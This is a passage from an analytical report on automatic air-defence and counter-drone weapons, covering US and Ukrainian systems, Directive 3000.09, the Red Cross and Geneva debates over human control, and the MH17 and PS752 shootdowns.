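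Over ten years, the base would see about 10,400 light aircraft. To be confident that the software would make no more than one mistake among them, testers would have to run it on some 31,000 varied pictures of light aircraft without a single error. The result would hold only for conditions like those in the pictures, and engineers would have to repeat much of the work after retraining the software. The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, calls live testing across all combat scenarios "simply not feasible" in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) and wants simulations that testers keep checking against physical trials.

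Even when a firing rule can be checked, someone still has to check it, as Patriot's broad criteria for anti-radiation missiles showed in 2003. Rules based on speed and size cannot distinguish a gull from a quadcopter, so for small drones the practical alternative to a classifier is a person looking at the same picture.

### MADIS and the Bullfrog gun

The US Marine Corps' main mobile defence against drones is the Marine Air Defense Integrated System (MADIS), a pair of armoured vehicles. According to Naval News' *The Philippines meets its NMESIS in Balikatan exercise*, one carries the radar, and both have a camera, a jammer, a 30 mm cannon and a machine gun. The other also has Stinger missiles. The radar vehicle can send an encrypted identification friend or foe (IFF) query, which helps identify military aircraft but not civilian aircraft or birds.

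The MADIS computer detects and tracks objects. A Marine programme manager quoted in Adcock (2025), *U.S. Marine Corps fields MADIS to 1st LAAD*, said the system would also provide "automatic target recognition and weapon assignment" to shorten engagements and reduce the operator's mental load. A Marine operates the weapons from the gunner's seat. Public descriptions mention no mode in which MADIS fires without that Marine, though the computer may already have labelled the target and proposed a weapon by the time the Marine fires.

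Few performance figures are available. Vander Velde (2025) reports in the Marine Corps article *Rapid Innovation, Real-World Impact* that a live-fire exercise in September 2025 "validated the system's performance", but gives no number of shots or hits. A Naval News reporter watched MADIS vehicles shoot down quadcopters and fixed-wing drones in the Philippines in April 2026. At the same exercise, a Stinger hit its target on the first attempt, while the cannon missed with several bursts before bringing down a drone, according to Digi24's *Armata americană a găsit o cale să doboare drone*, a Romanian summary of a Wall Street Journal report. Harici's *US Marines test lower-cost counter-drone system to reduce missile dependence*, which draws on the same report, gives the price of five cannon rounds as $11,250 and of one Stinger as about $430,000. A few missed bursts are therefore affordable, as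 long as the rounds do not endanger people below.

In July 2026 the Marines chose Bullfrog, a robotic machine gun from Allen Control Systems, for the lighter version of MADIS. Its software detects, identifies and tracks a target, then prompts the operator for permission to fire, according to TechSpot's *The Marines' new AI gun can track and target people*. Military Times later described the gun as designed to fire automatically, which fits the maker's account only if "automatically" means after the operator approves. The company advertises a cost as low as $10 per kill, but neither article gives a hit rate.

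TechSpot raises the concern that human oversight shrinks to one decision, made under pressure and based largely on what the software has found. The Patriot crew had the same problem with the Tornado, but a Bullfrog operator may have a picture to look at. A drone flying at 50 metres per second takes 16 seconds to cross the gun's 800-metre range, which is enough time to glance at the picture if drones come one at a time.

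Company footage shows Bullfrog switching from flying objects to targets on the ground. The maker says Bullfrog can identify people but has software protections against engaging them without human oversight. A gun that selects only targets moving faster than 100 metres per second cannot select a pedestrian, but one that selects targets by recognising images lacks that protection, so its makers have to add another.

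### Ukrainian turrets and interceptor drones

Ukraine's Sky Sentinel is a heavy machine gun on a rotating turret. The U.S. Army's *Sky Sentinel* (2026) puts its price at $150,000 and notes its short range and weakness in bad weather. Kyiv Post quotes the developers as saying that soldiers only have to set the turret up and connect it to radar, after which it finds, tracks and fires at targets "all autonomously". ITC.ua, a Ukrainian technology site, reports that a person must authorise fire, to reduce the risk of error. The official platform UNITED24 Media describes the turret's independence mainly as not needing a soldier to aim it. Sky Sentinel therefore probably worked in semi-automatic mode at that stage, and the developers were advertising its automatic aiming.

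The Sky Sentinel turret has a short combat record. Militarnyi's *Sky Sentinel* credits one prototype with four Shaheds, and DroneXL (2025) reports an officer's statement that the turret had shot down at least six drones. Both counts come from the Ukrainian side and leave out the drones it missed.

The mode matters more against some targets than others. Sky Sentinel has a range of up to 1,500 metres, which a Shahed flying at 50 metres per second crosses in 30 seconds. Its developers claim it can hit targets moving at 800 km/h, which would cross that distance in under seven seconds. A crew has time to look carefully at a Shahed, but would have only seconds to stop a cruise missile, like a Phalanx crew.

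In 2026 the Ukrainian defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, described another turret that finds and tracks a drone and calculates its path. The operator then presses a button to confirm. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine tests AI-powered turret to shoot down Russian drones* reported that more than ten units were using it. Fedorov stressed that it can destroy fibre-optic drones, which jammers cannot affect.

Ukraine also sends drones to hit other drones. In Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator*, Fedorov says that the operator selects a target with one click, the interceptor flies to it, and its software recognises the target and steers the final approach. The "95%" in the headline is the share of the process the machine performs, not its success rate. In a demonstration of a different interceptor, the operator flew the first part by hand, the software marked the target, and the operator switched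 on automatic tracking and kept the final decision. That interceptor's maker trained its software on more than 10,000 videos of interceptions and reported dozens of AI-assisted interceptions among thousands in total, according to The Public's *Ukraine is testing AI-powered interceptor drones to combat ‘Shaheds’*.

The order of these steps affects how much the operator knows when approving a shot. An operator who clicks on a distant radar track approves the shot before anyone has seen a clear picture, and the software identifies the target only at the end. If the software then selects something else nearby, the interceptor could hit the wrong object, as an Iron Dome interceptor did when it struck an Israeli patrol boat. An operator who decides after the camera has found the target is better informed, but needs a video link that lasts until then. The US Marines chose a third arrangement for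 their bases. Their Anvil interceptor tracks by itself but strikes only on an operator's command, after the track has been designated hostile. Marine Corps Systems Command's *PM GBAD successfully demonstrates kinetic interceptor capability* (2026) reports a successful test that March, again without a hit rate.

### Pressure to fire faster

In August 2025 Lieutenant General Sean Gainey, who headed the US Army's Space and Missile Defense Command, said he wanted systems to identify a threat and then "auto-select" the right weapon. "We will push the boundaries on that, because we have to," he said in Defense One's *Drone defenses will need to act first, ask later, commander says*. The reporter understood him to want defences accurate and trustworthy enough to shoot without involving a human. He is not quoted as saying this, and a computer can choose the weapon and still wait for permission to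 fire. He also thought that adding sensors, intelligence and people mattered more than autonomy.

His argument depends on swarms, and it is strongest where one operator supervises many guns. A turret that needs five seconds to aim and fire at each drone can engage six in the 30 seconds that Shaheds take to cross its range. An operator who needs three seconds to approve each shot can approve the next one while the gun is busy with the last, so removing the operator would save only the first three seconds. If the same operator had to approve shots for ten such turrets, they could approve only ten in 30 seconds, while the guns could engage 60 drones. Adding operators would also solve this, but armies are short of them.

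The Pentagon has pressed for faster approval of counter-drone weapons. A memorandum from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, dated 5 November 2026, tells officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the Pentagon's counter-drone task force. According to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, the memorandum corrects a September version, mostly by changing which lawyers handle the reviews. The September version already told approvers to treat delays as operational risks (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*).

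The memorandum concerns buying and fielding, and it does not order crews to fire sooner. According to the Pentagon's announcement of the September version, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, the memorandum leaves the rules for operational use unchanged and does not permit compromises to public safety. But it does shorten the checks before use. Legal reviews should generally take 10 days, and services may not repeat a safety review of the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. The announcement does not settle whether retraining a gun's classifier counts as a material change, so a retrained gun might not get a new safety review.

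The idea of a "risk of inaction" is sensible, since a base without a working defence is exposed and a slow official is rarely blamed for it. But ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that officials must sign an explanation for every refusal, and the principles it lists include no matching duty for an approval that turns out badly. This gives officials who want to avoid trouble a reason to approve.

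### Aircraft overhead and people below

Four days after Hegseth's corrected memorandum, five American departments announced an agreement meant to protect civil aviation from counter-drone weapons. Jammers can disrupt the radar, communications and satellite navigation of passing airliners. *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) will quickly assess the risks of proposed systems, recommend ways to reduce those risks and restrict airspace if it thinks more protection is needed. The departments did not publish the agreement, and their release mentions no FAA power to veto a weapon, so the most the agency can do may be to keep aircraft away from it.

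On 9 February 2026 border officers near El Paso, Texas, fired a military laser at metallic party balloons that they took for drug-cartel drones. Nobody had coordinated the use of the laser with the FAA, which then temporarily closed the airspace within 11 miles of the city's airport, according to *Defending the Homeland*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief. The officers evidently made the mistake themselves. A well-trained classifier might have done better, but it might also have done worse if its training pictures included no balloons. In November Hegseth cited the southern border as proof that the military could deploy lasers "rapidly and safely alongside civilian aviation".

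Guns endanger people on the ground as well. A heavy machine-gun bullet like Sky Sentinel's can travel more than six kilometres, over four times its useful range against a drone, and the gun has to fire at a shallow angle to hit a low-flying target. Ukrainian crews can accept that risk when a Shahed with a large warhead is heading for an apartment block. Over an American city, where the object may be a hobbyist's quadcopter, the bullets could easily do more harm than the drone.

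## The rules governments have written, and the dispute over human control

Crews' rules of engagement are mostly secret, but some governments publish the policy behind them. The most detailed public example is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. It covers guided weapons that can choose their own targets, but not mines, and contains an exemption for defences like Phalanx.

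### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The current US directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines autonomous weapons as those that, once activated, select and engage targets by themselves. Semi-autonomous weapons engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Such a group can be a particular flight of enemy aircraft, but not a whole class of targets. By the directive's definitions, Phalanx is therefore autonomous when a captain switches it to automatic against any incoming missile, because the captain has not selected a target.

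A weapon still counts as semi-autonomous if its computer finds, identifies and ranks the targets and chooses when to fire, as long as an operator decides which ones to engage. If a soldier ordered the shot at the British Tornado in 2003, as seems likely, Patriot was semi-autonomous under this definition, even though the soldier knew little about the target except the computer's wrong label.

The directive's central requirement is that weapons of both kinds be designed to let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The directive does not define "appropriate" or require a human in the loop.

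The requirements for design, testing and training are more concrete. Testers must try the weapon under realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area that the commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or ask the operator. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see what state the system is in, and switch its functions on and off. The armed services must certify that operators know what the weapon can do, and must keep reviewing the training.

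These rules address the right problems. The Patriot crews of 2003 did not understand how their computer classified aircraft, and the sailors on *Gettysburg* did not know that their IFF had failed. But *Gettysburg* shot down the Hornet 12 years after the Pentagon first issued the directive. Patriot and Aegis are both decades older than the directive, and a written standard for displays does little to improve equipment already in service unless somebody pays for the changes.

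The directive also sets a standard for the override. People must be able to stop an "operator-supervised" weapon's engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", even if the weapon is malfunctioning. At 75 rounds a second, a Phalanx fires 150 rounds in the two seconds an operator takes to react. Those rounds harm nobody in empty sea but may kill people if a friendly ship is behind the target, so the same gun can meet the standard in one place and fail it in another.

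### The exemption for bases and ships

A new autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before the armed forces field it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The under secretary for research joins them for the first approval, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second.

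Operator-supervised weapons do not need this review if they engage "materiel targets" in local defence against sudden or mass attacks on crewed bases, vehicles, ships or aircraft. Ordinary procurement reviews still apply, though ExecutiveGov reports that Hegseth's memorandum has shortened some of them for counter-drone weapons.

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) explicitly excluded weapons that select humans as targets from the exemption from senior review. The later version replaced that exclusion with the words "materiel targets". Neither version bans weapons that select people, but they must go through the senior review, and officials may approve them. Military aircraft are materiel even with a crew aboard, so a weapon that fires at them automatically can qualify for the exemption. The exemption also depends on how the armed forces intend to use the weapon, so a gun does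 not lose it by hitting an airliner by mistake.

The 2023 version added an exemption for weapons that defend drones and uncrewed vessels. The usual argument for automatic fire, that a crew will die if nobody shoots in time, doesn't apply when there is no crew. The exemption also leaves out the condition that the attack be sudden or large.

The table applies these rules to a new American weapon with an automatic mode and a supervising operator.

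| Intended use | Senior review needed? |
|---|---|
| Defending its own crewed ship against missiles | No |
| Defending a base against rockets | No |
| Defending an uncrewed boat against drones | No, even if the attack is small and slow |
| Defending troops on the move against ballistic missiles | Unclear, because marching troops are neither an installation nor a crewed platform |
| Selecting people as targets | Yes |

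The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need, even for weapons that are not exempt from it. Human Rights Watch, which called the 2023 directive an "inadequate response" to the dangers, noted that no weapon was known to have gone through the review as of 2019. The exemption is probably part of the reason, because it covers most of the automatic weapons that American forces have used for years.

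A weapon can also avoid the review by being semi-autonomous, provided it has no mode in which the armed forces *intend* it to act autonomously. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, points out that some weapons could already run autonomously and are semi-autonomous only as a matter of policy. Keeping a human in the loop for such a weapon depends on an order that a later commander might want to change. The directive forbids commanders to use a weapon outside the exempt categories without specific approval, so the change would at least need that approval.

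### The rewrite ordered in 2026 and the new targeting doctrine

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days (by 3 September) and to review it every year. The order, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), asks for "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, which a human on the loop could satisfy. As of early December, the 2023 version of the directive still appears to be the latest public one. The memorandum also provides for a classified annex, and some of the new policy may never become public.

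In April the Pentagon had already approved a revised doctrine on joint targeting, the procedures American forces use to decide what to fire at. Bloomberg News obtained a copy and, in a report republished by NDTV, described a new chapter on the future of targeting. The chapter contrasts current practice, in which a human initiates actions, with future systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war and the progress of rivals may require "completely autonomous systems".

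This is a smaller change for air defence than it sounds, because Phalanx crews have monitored a machine that initiates fire since 1980. The new element is applying the arrangement to targeting in general, where the target may be a building with people inside and there may be hours to decide. The chapter describes a possible future and does not authorise crews to do anything new today. The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and holds commanders responsible for following the law of war.

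A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. That is hard to reconcile with the automatic modes of Phalanx and Patriot, unless "AI" excludes weapons with fixed rules or the official counted switching on the mode as the critical decision. Lord Astor's 2014 statement about Phalanx had the same ambiguity.

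Congress may write the standard into law. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes a bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved on 10 June. It would keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and define part of it by requiring that operators be able to supervise the weapon, stop it and take manual control, and that the weapon record why it chose each target. The failure of Patriot's data recorders in 2003 shows why such records matter. The House version left more to the Pentagon, and in the summer it was uncertain whether the Senate's rules would become law.

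### Britain and the Red Cross

In March 2013 Lord Astor told the House of Lords that a limited number of naval defences could operate in automatic mode, and that naval personnel would always be involved in setting the parameters. In 2014 he said that a human must authorise the release of weapons, even from Phalanx. The two answers suggest that the British government counted decisions made before an attack as human control. If so, a gun could fire without anyone approving the shot and still be consistent with the government's assurance.

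Britain's Ministry of Defence committed itself in 2022 to "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. It explained that this could mean real-time supervision or control through the weapon's settings. Neither this commitment nor the American phrase about human judgment requires a person to approve each shot. An article on The Cove compares the two in a review of the wording used by Australia's allies.

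The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants firmer limits. In May 2021 it recommended banning autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people. For all others, it recommended limits on the types of target, the duration and area of use, and the number of attacks. It also recommended limiting the situations in which they are used, for example to places without civilians, and requiring human supervisors who can step in and switch the weapon off.

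Phalanx on a warship in open water meets nearly all of these conditions. It fires at missiles, from one place, for as long as the captain leaves it in automatic mode. The condition about civilians was harder to meet with C-RAM outside Baghdad, which may be one reason the army kept a person in the loop there and used self-destructing shells.

The ICRC has since made its limit on targets more exact. In a paper for the 2026 United Nations talks, it proposes restricting autonomous weapons to targets that are military "by nature" (ICRC, 2026). A rocket or a warship is military by nature, whereas a bridge becomes a military target only when an army uses it. An ordinary quadcopter carrying a grenade may not qualify, since it is a consumer product that somebody has turned into a weapon. If so, the rule would allow automatic fire at a Shahed but not at many of the small drones that armies now most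 want to shoot down automatically. This reading is open to dispute, and a treaty would need to settle it.

### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. In September 2025 they were still arguing over how to define them. Varella (2025), in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, reports that the chair revised the definition mid-session and that delegates debated Red Cross wording on the weapon's "critical functions" the next day.

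Air defences in automatic mode fall within the definition that emerged, but the restrictions would probably still allow them. According to ThePrint, the draft discussed in March 2026 required "context appropriate human judgment and control". A navy can argue that when a gun has five seconds to fire, the context allows people only to site it well, switch it on at the right time and watch it.

The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, its chair told a later meeting, according to a United Nations transcript. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described the agreed definition as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. Türkiye, however, put on record that the text's references to control and judgment created no new legal standards and did not require constant, direct human control throughout a weapon's use, according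 to the United Nations transcript of the closing statements.

The treaty's members met in November to decide what to do with the text. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, proposed negotiating a binding agreement, and around 100 supported binding rules within a fairly short time. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. All three operate automatic air defences, but the article does not link their opposition to those weapons, and the countries may care more about weapons they have yet to build.

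Because the treaty works by consensus, a single country can block a decision. The members compromised on a two-year process to draw up an instrument, during which experts will also recommend whether it should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The month before, 163 states had backed a call for negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto. For now, no treaty specifically regulates these weapons, and the ordinary law of war applies to them.

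### The case for existing air defences

Defenders of automatic air defences make several mutually supporting arguments. Scharre (2023), who set out much of the case in his paper with Horowitz, led the Pentagon group that drafted the 2012 directive, so the directive's exemption unsurprisingly rests on similar reasoning.

One argument for letting these weapons fire automatically is that their targets are objects. A soldier deciding whether to shoot a person may have to judge whether that person is a civilian, wounded or trying to surrender. An incoming mortar shell is always a lawful target, so reliably recognising one settles the main legal question. The argument is strong for rockets and shells but weaker for aircraft, which may have friendly soldiers or civilians aboard, and it doesn't cover whoever is behind the target when the rounds miss.

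Commanders also limit where and when the weapon fires. A ship's gun protects one ship, reaches a few kilometres, and can stay in standby until there is a threat. On this view, the captain exercises judgment by switching the gun to automatic after checking the surroundings and accepting the risk. Leaving it in standby is also risky. The crew of *Stark* did so, and 37 sailors died when missiles hit the ship.

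Engineers can also test a fixed rule against thousands of recorded flights before anyone relies on it, whereas nobody knows exactly what a soldier under fire will do. This testing makes the weapon predictable in the sense that matters to the Red Cross, but only if it includes the difficult cases. Nobody appears to have tested Patriot's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles well enough against a friendly jet descending towards its base.

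The defenders also point out that a supervisor can stop the gun or cut its power if it goes wrong. This limits the damage from a bad rule or a broken part, which would not be possible with a weapon that had flown out of reach.

The most persuasive argument against requiring human approval for each engagement is the lack of time. Against the fastest missiles, a Phalanx that waits two seconds for approval would fire too late to prevent a hit. A rule that protects other people from a ship's gun by exposing the crew to that risk needs a better justification than unease about machines.

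These arguments are strongest together, because a weak override matters less if nobody is nearby to hit, and a crude firing rule matters less if the gun is on only during an attack. In Iraq in 2003, several of the protections failed at once, when the sky was crowded, the firing criteria were broad and crews had learned to trust the machine.

The argument about testing is also harder to make for the newest weapons. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, reported on ten Pentagon projects that use AI to identify targets, process surveillance or help with decisions. Officials on six had identified risks in using their systems operationally, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor their system continuously after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).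 The sample is small, covers projects at different stages and does not include guns like Phalanx. But it suggests that a good record of testing fixed rules should not be assumed to apply to a drone gun with an image classifier.

### Bode and Watts: control without meaning

The title of Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts's *Meaning-less Human Control* is a play on "meaningful human control", the standard that campaigners want in a treaty. Bode and Watts argue that decades of automation have left the people present when air defences fire with too little to do, and that governments have treated this as acceptable.

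One argument in the dispute over human control is that automation has changed the operator's job. Engineers automated tracking, then identification, then the choice of weapon, and each step was a sensible response to faster attacks. As a result, operators who used to work out what an object was now watch a computer do it. They are still responsible for stopping a wrong shot, but they no longer do most of the work that would reveal one.

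They argue that the operator usually lacks what a real decision needs. There may be only seconds to act, and the operator may not know how the software chooses its labels or when it tends to be wrong. The operator may also have only the data that produced a label to check it against, as the Iron Dome officers found when their computer classified machine-gun bullets as rockets. An operator in this position can press a button but adds little judgment by doing so. Hawley's findings on Patriot crews support much of this, although he draws a more practical conclusion and wants better training and a more flexible automatic mode.

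Bode and Watts think that international standards come from practice as well as treaties. In their view, when dozens of countries operate air defences with a nominal supervisor and describe this as normal, they set the standard for how much human control is appropriate. This happens in design offices and training schools, without public debate. When governments later discuss weapons that attack vehicles or people, they can point to an arrangement that everyone has already accepted. Bode and Watts argue that leaving air defences out of the treaty talks because they are old and defensive would lock in this low standard. They therefore want governments to study these weapons closely and write their requirements for operators into law.

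Some of what has happened since fits their prediction. The 2023 directive extended the exemption for defending crews to cover defending drones, and the 2026 targeting doctrine describes human monitoring, long familiar in air defence, as a future model for targeting in general. But two examples from one country do not show that air defence caused the change. The doctrine cites the speed of war and competition with rivals, which might have led to the same conclusion if Phalanx had never existed.

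Existing air defences could also set a stricter precedent than Bode and Watts fear. The Red Cross's limits on targets, place and duration closely resemble how a careful navy uses a close-in gun. A government that copied the whole arrangement would get a weapon that fires at missiles, near its own base, for short periods. The danger Bode and Watts describe arises when governments copy the weak supervision without the limits. The treaty talks can influence whether that happens, but the wording on human control agreed so far would not by itself prevent it.

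### Sharkey on machine speed

In *Staying in the Loop* (2016), Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist who has campaigned against autonomous weapons, uses psychology to explain why human supervision weakens as machines get faster. He draws on the distinction, familiar from Daniel Kahneman's work, between fast, automatic thinking and slow deliberation. Fast thinking works well for catching a ball, but it is a poor way to check whether a target is legitimate because it tends to suppress doubt, look for confirmation, invent causes and ignore missing evidence.

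Sharkey ranks five degrees of human control, from most to least. In the first, a person deliberates about a target before starting an attack. In the second, the program lists targets and a person chooses from them. In the third, the program selects a target and a person must approve it. In the fourth, the program selects a target and a person has only a limited time to veto the attack. In the fifth, the program attacks with no human involvement. He objects especially to the fourth, because a short deadline encourages people to trust the machine and leaves no time for doubt. If the person does nothing, the attack goes ahead, which reverses the law's presumption in favour of civilians in doubtful cases.

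The *Vincennes* crew showed the kind of thinking Sharkey describes when they interpreted later data to fit the announcement of an F-14. But a person ordered that shot and had more than three minutes to decide. So fast thinking can spoil a decision even at Sharkey's higher levels of human control, and a few extra seconds may not produce deliberation.

In *The Evitability of Autonomous Robot Warfare* (2012), Sharkey separated guns like Phalanx, which sense and react to military objects, from the weapons he wants to ban. He accepted them because they repeat a small set of programmed actions in fairly predictable surroundings, with people ready to shut them down. This reasoning applies less well to a C-RAM gun beside a city, or a turret looking for drones among light aircraft, than to a ship's gun at sea, because their surroundings are less predictable.

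### When a person makes the result worse

Adding a person to an automated system does not always make it safer. Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023), a study of the law on human oversight of algorithms, that a person and a machine together form a new system with its own ways of failing. Lawmakers who add a person to fix a machine's errors often give that person a job nobody could do well.

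In air defence, a person can harm the result by delaying a necessary shot, by stopping one that was right, or by ordering one that the machine would not have taken. The delay is the easiest to work out. Suppose that the computer flags *T* real missiles and also wrongly flags *F* friendly aircraft. Let *q* be the chance that the operator fails to act in time, and assume, generously, that an operator who does act always decides correctly. With a human in the loop, inaction means that the weapon does not fire, so about *qT* missiles go unopposed. With a human on the loop, inaction means that it does fire, so it shoots at about *qF* friendly aircraft. If letting a missile through does harm *M* and a wrong shot does harm *W*, the human in the loop is the better choice only when

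*qFW* > *qTM*, or *FW* > *TM*.

Which arrangement does less harm depends on how many of the flagged tracks are really missiles and how bad each mistake would be. The operator's slowness, *q*, affects how much harm each arrangement does, but it cancels out when the two are compared. The table assumes that operators are too late 30% of the time.

| Situation | Human in the loop: missiles not engaged | Human on the loop: friendly aircraft fired on |
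|---|---|---|
| Quiet sky: 1 missile, 10 aircraft wrongly flagged | 0.3 | 3 |
| As in Iraq in 2003: 9 missiles, 2 aircraft | 2.7 | 0.6 |
| Mass attack: 900 missiles, 2 aircraft | 270 | 0.6 |

During a mass attack, requiring human approval before firing makes sense only if shooting down a friendly aircraft is as bad as hundreds of missile hits. On a quiet day with friendly jets returning, requiring approval is clearly better. This supports having both automatic and approval modes and switching between them as air traffic changes, rather than leaving either on by habit.

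The formula overstates how well people perform, because operators who act in time may still be wrong. If they accept the computer's label, both arrangements give the same result, as with the Tornado. The *Vincennes* case was worse, because the crew misread accurate data and saw a threat that did not exist. The proportion of missiles among the flagged tracks also depends on the firing rule, so a designer can reduce *F* by tightening the criteria, without changing the crew's job.

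Critics of automatic fire can accept all of this. Bode and Watts object to poor control, such as control by a person who lacks time and information. They propose improving the operator's position, which in some cases may mean changing the weapon. The reply is a stronger objection to a rule that only requires a human in the loop, because a tired officer could comply with that rule by approving every track on the screen.

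### Facts and standards

Much of this dispute is about facts that better records could settle. The table sorts the main claims.

| Claim | What kind of claim it is | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The weapons aim only at objects | Fact | The firing rules and the record of what they hit |
| A person can stop a wrong shot | Fact, and it varies by weapon | Reaction times and records of shots that crews stopped |
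| Approving each shot is too slow | Fact for a given missile and range | Calculation and trials |
| Operators do not understand the machine | Fact | Tests of crews, like those that Hawley's team observed |
| Accepting weak control lowers the standard for later weapons | Fact, but hard to prove | Evidence of what later designers and officials copied |
| Setting the limits beforehand counts as human control | Standard | Argument about responsibility |
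| Control over these weapons is "meaningless" or "appropriate" | Standard, applied to facts | Agreement on how much time and knowledge is enough |

The words "meaningful" and "appropriate" both describe the control an operator has and judge whether it is enough, which helps explain why the debate rarely moves. A naval officer and a campaigner can agree that an operator has five seconds and a track on a screen. The officer calls this appropriate because nothing better is possible against that missile, while the campaigner calls it meaningless because nobody could make a considered decision that way. Both may be describing the operator's position correctly. They disagree about whether an arrangement with such a weak human check can be justified.

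Governments have to judge how many friendly aircrew they may risk to protect a ship, and whether those aircrew are owed a human decision even when a computer would make fewer mistakes. Measurement alone cannot settle either question. A government can reasonably accept more risk from automatic weapons for sailors who have joined a navy than for airline passengers, who have not agreed to that risk. Directive 3000.09 leaves these judgements to officials and commanders, whereas the Red Cross would settle some of them in advance by law.

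The factual questions are easier to answer, but the armed forces hold most of the evidence. They know how often operators overrode a weapon, how often they should have done so, and how many near misses nobody reported. The Senate committee's bill, as Liang describes it, would create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This would help the Pentagon even if it stayed secret, but it could settle arguments in Geneva only if governments shared it.

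## Who has been killed, and who or what decided to fire

Most of the people air-defence weapons have killed by mistake were aboard airliners. The cruiser *Vincennes* shot down one in 1988, and missile launchers on land shot down two more, over Ukraine in 2014 and near Tehran in 2020. A person probably ordered the shot each time, so these disasters are poor evidence about automatic fire.

### Malaysia Airlines Flight 17

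On 17 July 2014 a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 (MH17) over eastern Ukraine, killing all 283 passengers and 15 crew. Separatists were fighting the Ukrainian army there. According to the District Court of The Hague's *Transcript of the MH17 judgment hearing* (2022), the missile came from a Buk, a Soviet-designed mobile launcher, in a farm field near Pervomaiskyi. The judges also found that Russia had overall control of the separatists, which Russia denies.

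Nobody has publicly identified the launcher's crew. DutchNews.nl (2022) reported that the court's documents did not show who gave the order to fire, or why. According to NL Times' *Court* (2022), the judges thought the people involved had apparently taken the airliner for a military aircraft. In 2023 the Dutch police announced that the international investigators had exhausted their leads and were suspending their work.

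A Buk launcher normally works with a radar vehicle and a command vehicle, but this one was operating alone, according to Bode and Watts. Its crew could probably see the target's height but had no link to the civilian air traffic system. They had reason to expect military aircraft, because Ukraine had lost more than ten over the region in the previous four weeks. But the height should have made them hesitate, because Ukraine had closed its eastern airspace to civilian flights only below 32,000 feet, and MH17 was at 33,000 feet, where most of the traffic was civilian. At 250 metres per second the airliner took two minutes to cover 30 km, roughly the missile's reach, so the crew probably had time to consider this.

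The firing mode is unknown, though Bode and Watts think the Buk may have been in automatic or semi-automatic mode. The District Court of The Hague (2022) did not settle this when it convicted Leonid Kharchenko, a separatist commander, of intentionally causing the crash together with others. The judges said that such a weapon "is not fired by accident", which rules out a stray launch, but a crew that switched on automatic mode and waited would also have acted intentionally. An ordered shot is still more likely, since a single launcher fired one missile at one aircraft.

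### Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752

On 8 January 2020 Iran fired missiles at two bases in Iraq that housed American troops, and its air defences went on high alert for a counterattack. Hours later, a Russian-made Tor-M1 battery fired two missiles at Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 (PS752), a Boeing 737 that had just taken off from Tehran. All 176 people aboard died. The head of Iran's civil aviation authority said that it was "scientifically" impossible for a missile to have hit the plane, but three days after the crash Iran admitted that its missiles had hit it.

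The same authority later blamed a series of mistakes by the battery. It said the crew had moved the launcher without realigning its radar, so every bearing was wrong by 107 degrees. An airliner climbing away from the airport therefore looked like an object approaching Tehran from the south-west. The operator tried to report it to his command centre, but the message did not get through. Procedure required him to hold fire until he had permission, but he fired anyway. He launched the second missile about 30 seconds after the first. Canadian officials, whose country lost many citizens and residents on the flight, objected that Iran had published too little evidence to support this account.

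The operator was a human in the loop, under orders not to fire unless somebody else agreed. Nothing in the launcher enforced that order, so the safeguard depended on his obeying it while he believed a cruise missile was coming. Automatic mode would probably not have saved the aircraft either. According to a description that Bode and Watts quote, a Tor in that mode targets every object that its IFF does not recognise as friendly, and an airliner cannot answer a military query.

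Bode and Watts object to the label "human error" for such cases because it draws attention away from how little information the machine gives its operator. Their criticism is fair for MH17 but weaker for PS752 if Iran is right that the missile crew caused the false bearing.

### A German frigate and an American drone

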